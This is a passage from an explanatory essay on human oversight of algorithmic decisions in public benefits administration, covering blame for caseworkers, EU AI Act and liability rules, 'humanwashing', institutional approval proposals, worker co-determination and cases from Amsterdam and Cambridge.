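| Time | With 200 claims to review in eight hours, each gets less than two and a half minutes. | The director |

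This caseworker meets none of the four conditions, and other people control all of them. Blaming the caseworker would be fair if they knew about the fault, had the claimant's new tenancy agreement on the screen, could order payment without asking anyone, had no queue, and still approved the refusal.

Most real cases are less clear. Caseworkers who skipped their training cannot use their ignorance as an excuse. Those who know they have too little time should tell a manager, and if the manager does nothing, most of the blame for later mistakes moves to the manager. Blaming one person more also does not always mean blaming another less. The director may deserve all the blame for an impossible workload, but a caseworker who ignored proof is still at fault for doing so. Green similarly argues that operators should not be completely immune, but that their accountability should depend on whether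 it was reasonable to expect that oversight from them.

The conditions closely match the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires the agency to provide. An agency that fails to provide them breaks the law and gives the caseworker an excuse, but the excuse depends on evidence that the agency holds. Its logs record that the caseworker clicked "approve" after two minutes, but may not record that a manager had discouraged overrides at a meeting.

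### What liability law provides

The AI Act imposes its duties and fines on organisations in the supply chain, mainly providers and deployers. Caseworkers are neither, so regulators cannot fine them for poor oversight under the Act. The agency may still discipline a caseworker for negligence under other laws. In Germany, the constitution generally makes the state liable when officials breach a duty they owe to a member of the public, but allows it to recover the money from officials who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

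An overseer can also face criminal charges. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish recounts that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving, and that the safety driver may have been streaming video. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for not paying attention, but Uber had given one person the kind of monitoring task that Fitts and his colleagues warned about in 1951.

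None of this compensates a claimant. The GDPR allows people to claim damages from an organisation that breaches it, and national law may make public bodies liable for their officials' mistakes. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* says it would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from providers and presumed causation under certain conditions. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), in October.

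The directive might not have helped the benefits claimant anyway. The think tank cep noted that the directive did not apply where an AI system had only provided information for a decision. The Commission reasoned that claimants could then trace the damage to a human act, as in any ordinary case. A caseworker's approval might therefore have denied the claimant the new rules on evidence, even if the caseworker had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

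### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes this exclusion as an incentive to claim that a system had a "human in the loop" without being more explicit. The title adapts "greenwashing", which means making products sound better for the environment than they are. Humanwashing means citing human involvement to present a system in the best possible light while leaving out its possible drawbacks.

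One account traces part of the problem to the word "loop". In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and an engineer can point to where a person joins the circuit. In a benefits decision, information comes in from several registers and a letter goes out to the claimant, with no such return path. Being "in the loop" can also mean being kept informed, so the phrase can suggest control where a person only receives information.

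Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of that effect. These are good questions to put to the benefits agency, which might otherwise advertise its caseworkers as a safeguard when it buys the software and blame them when the software fails. But *Humanwashing* goes too far in suspecting any arrangement in which the human has no evident effect, since an attentive overseer of a very accurate system may rarely need to intervene. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

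### Liability for defective software

Under the EU's revised product liability rules, by contrast, a vendor could not escape liability by arguing that the caseworker should have caught the error. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If a defect and another person's omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the other party.

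This principle will seldom help benefit claimants, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Pure economic loss, infringements of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A claimant who only lost money through a wrongful refusal would therefore have no claim against the vendor under these rules. A claimant who developed medically certified depression might have a claim, but would have to link the illness to a defect in the software. The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so the claimant's best option is usually a claim against the agency.

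### Proposals to put the duty on the institution

Paying compensation after a failure does not stop an agency from relying on overseers who cannot do the job. Green therefore proposes that an agency should have to make its case before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions:

1. The agency explains why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses should be banned outright. For the rest, the more a decision requires discretion, and the less reliable the algorithm is, the smaller its role should be.
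2. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency shows that they can perform the planned oversight and that the combination improves decisions. Researchers test it first with laypeople and then with practitioners, before anyone uses it on real cases.
3. The agency plans how it will monitor the arrangement later, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
4. The agency publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body reviews it. The agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

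For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as they do when they make regulations.

The second step would change most for the benefits agency. If its tests showed that caseworkers added more errors than they removed, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard against mistakes. It would have to improve the review process, perhaps by sending caseworkers only the doubtful claims, or stop using the software. Under Green's proposal, the agency would discover the problem before any claimant lost money, and the director would find it harder to blame caseworkers afterwards.

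*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on democratic theory to address the same doubts about overseers. Because office-holders may be incompetent or dishonest, democracies limit their terms, divide powers and let courts review decisions. Building distrust into government in this way can give people more reason to trust it. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

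Under these principles, the benefits agency could require overseers to give reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for rejecting them, serve fixed terms, and decide difficult cases together. A separate unit could audit the overseers, claimants could take disputes to court, and the agency could publish the results. These measures would help with bad incentives as well as mistakes, since a director would find it harder to pressure a panel than one caseworker. But two reviewers may each rely on the other to read the file, so the agency would still need Green's tests.

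The AI Act contains a weaker version of Green's first stage. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. The benefits agency will have to describe how and how often it will use the software, who is likely to be affected, the risks to them, its oversight measures, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It will also have to send the results to the regulator.

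The agency must describe its oversight, but it does not have to prove that the oversight works or get the regulator's approval to begin. The Act encourages agencies to involve representatives of affected groups but does not require it. The duty has been postponed until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how agencies perform it. Catalonia's data protection authority published a method for such assessments in January 2025, with examples from real organisations. This suggests that the assessments are practicable but does not show that they will stop harmful systems.

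### Control by workers

Employees can also exercise control collectively, which could help caseworkers obtain the authority and time they need. An individual who refuses to review 200 claims a day risks a reprimand, while a staff council can negotiate the number. The AI Act gives workers little support for this, since an employer must inform them and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work but need not seek their agreement.

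Other laws go further. German works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if they cannot agree with the employer. Similar rules apply to staff in public bodies. These rules would plausibly cover software that logged every override, which would give employees a say over records that could protect claimants but also serve as evidence against caseworkers. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems with workers' representatives at least every two years. The deadline for implementing it has only just passed, so it is too early to judge the results.

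Consultation has already delayed some systems. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's rollout of AI tools because the company had started a pilot before its works council had finished the consultation. French employers generally have to wait for the council's opinion but do not have to follow it, so the employees gained time and information but could not block the tools.

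Workers' interests also differ from claimants'. A staff council might accept a harsh fraud score in return for job security, or oppose accurate software that would get people paid sooner. Collective control makes caseworkers less likely to be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, but claimants need their own representatives.

### Trials in Amsterdam and Cambridge

The closest recent test of these ideas is Smart Check, Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of it in June 2025. The city tested for bias and consulted experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often. Developers corrected this, but in a 2023 pilot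 with real applications the system was biased in other directions, including against women. It also did not clearly improve on caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

This is encouraging for Green's first stage, because the city looked for evidence and acted on it after spending a great deal of money. It is less encouraging that the welfare recipients' representatives could object to the pilot but not prevent it, and that the project ended because the city's leaders were willing to end it. Another city might have kept the software. Amsterdam also went back to selection by caseworkers, which may not be fair either.

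The Cambridge ordinance that Green used as a model recently faced a test. The city council had approved police cameras that read number plates, but in October 2025 it voted to pause them amid concern that the data might reach federal immigration authorities. In December the city ended its contract with the supplier, Flock Safety, which had installed two cameras without the city's knowledge. Elected representatives were thus able to reconsider an approval, but their oversight had not prevented the undisclosed installation. The case concerned surveillance rather than the supervision of decisions, so it supports Green's second stage only by analogy.

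### Who checks the institution

Green's proposal seems open to the objection that human control protects existing institutions. The agency would write its own justification, commission its own tests and choose what counts as an improvement. If the agency measured only how much fraud it detected, a system that wrongly refused many honest people could look like a success.

Democratic review helps only if the reviewers want something different from the agency. Suppose parliament has ordered the agency to cut spending, and most voters will never claim the benefit. Parliament might approve a severe system, and the director could then defend it by pointing to the vote. Green argues that even effective human oversight can legitimise an unjust algorithm, and democratic approval can do the same. The outright bans Green proposes would prevent some of these cases, but a majority could refuse to adopt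 them. Claimants therefore still need rights they can enforce in court against a policy parliament supports.

In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes adding an AI regulator that is independent of government and industry, has enforcement powers and answers to Parliament. Approvals for systems that pose a high risk to human rights would expire unless renewed, and an agency would need fresh authorisation to use a system for a new purpose. Auditors could provide technical evidence for court cases. Mackenzie-Gray Scott insists that individual members of the public should not have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves.

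Such an authority would answer the charge better than an agency's own assessment, because the agency would no longer judge whether its own evidence was good enough. Expiry dates would also return the burden of proof to the agency every few years. But an authority needs money and expertise, and a government that dislikes its decisions may provide too little of either. Its orders would also work only if agencies could stop using a system. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that British public bodies have over 1,500 AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion, and recommends buying software in ways that avoid dependence on one vendor. If the benefits agency has no other way to pay claims, an order to switch off the software would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

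Moving responsibility to an institution can also leave no one person to answer for a failure. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that the responsibility of each becomes hard to see. The agency could reduce this problem by having its director personally sign the justification, including the evidence that caseworkers can do what the agency expects of them. If the tests had shown that caseworkers missed most errors and the director had adopted the software anyway, a claimant's lawyer would know to question the director first.
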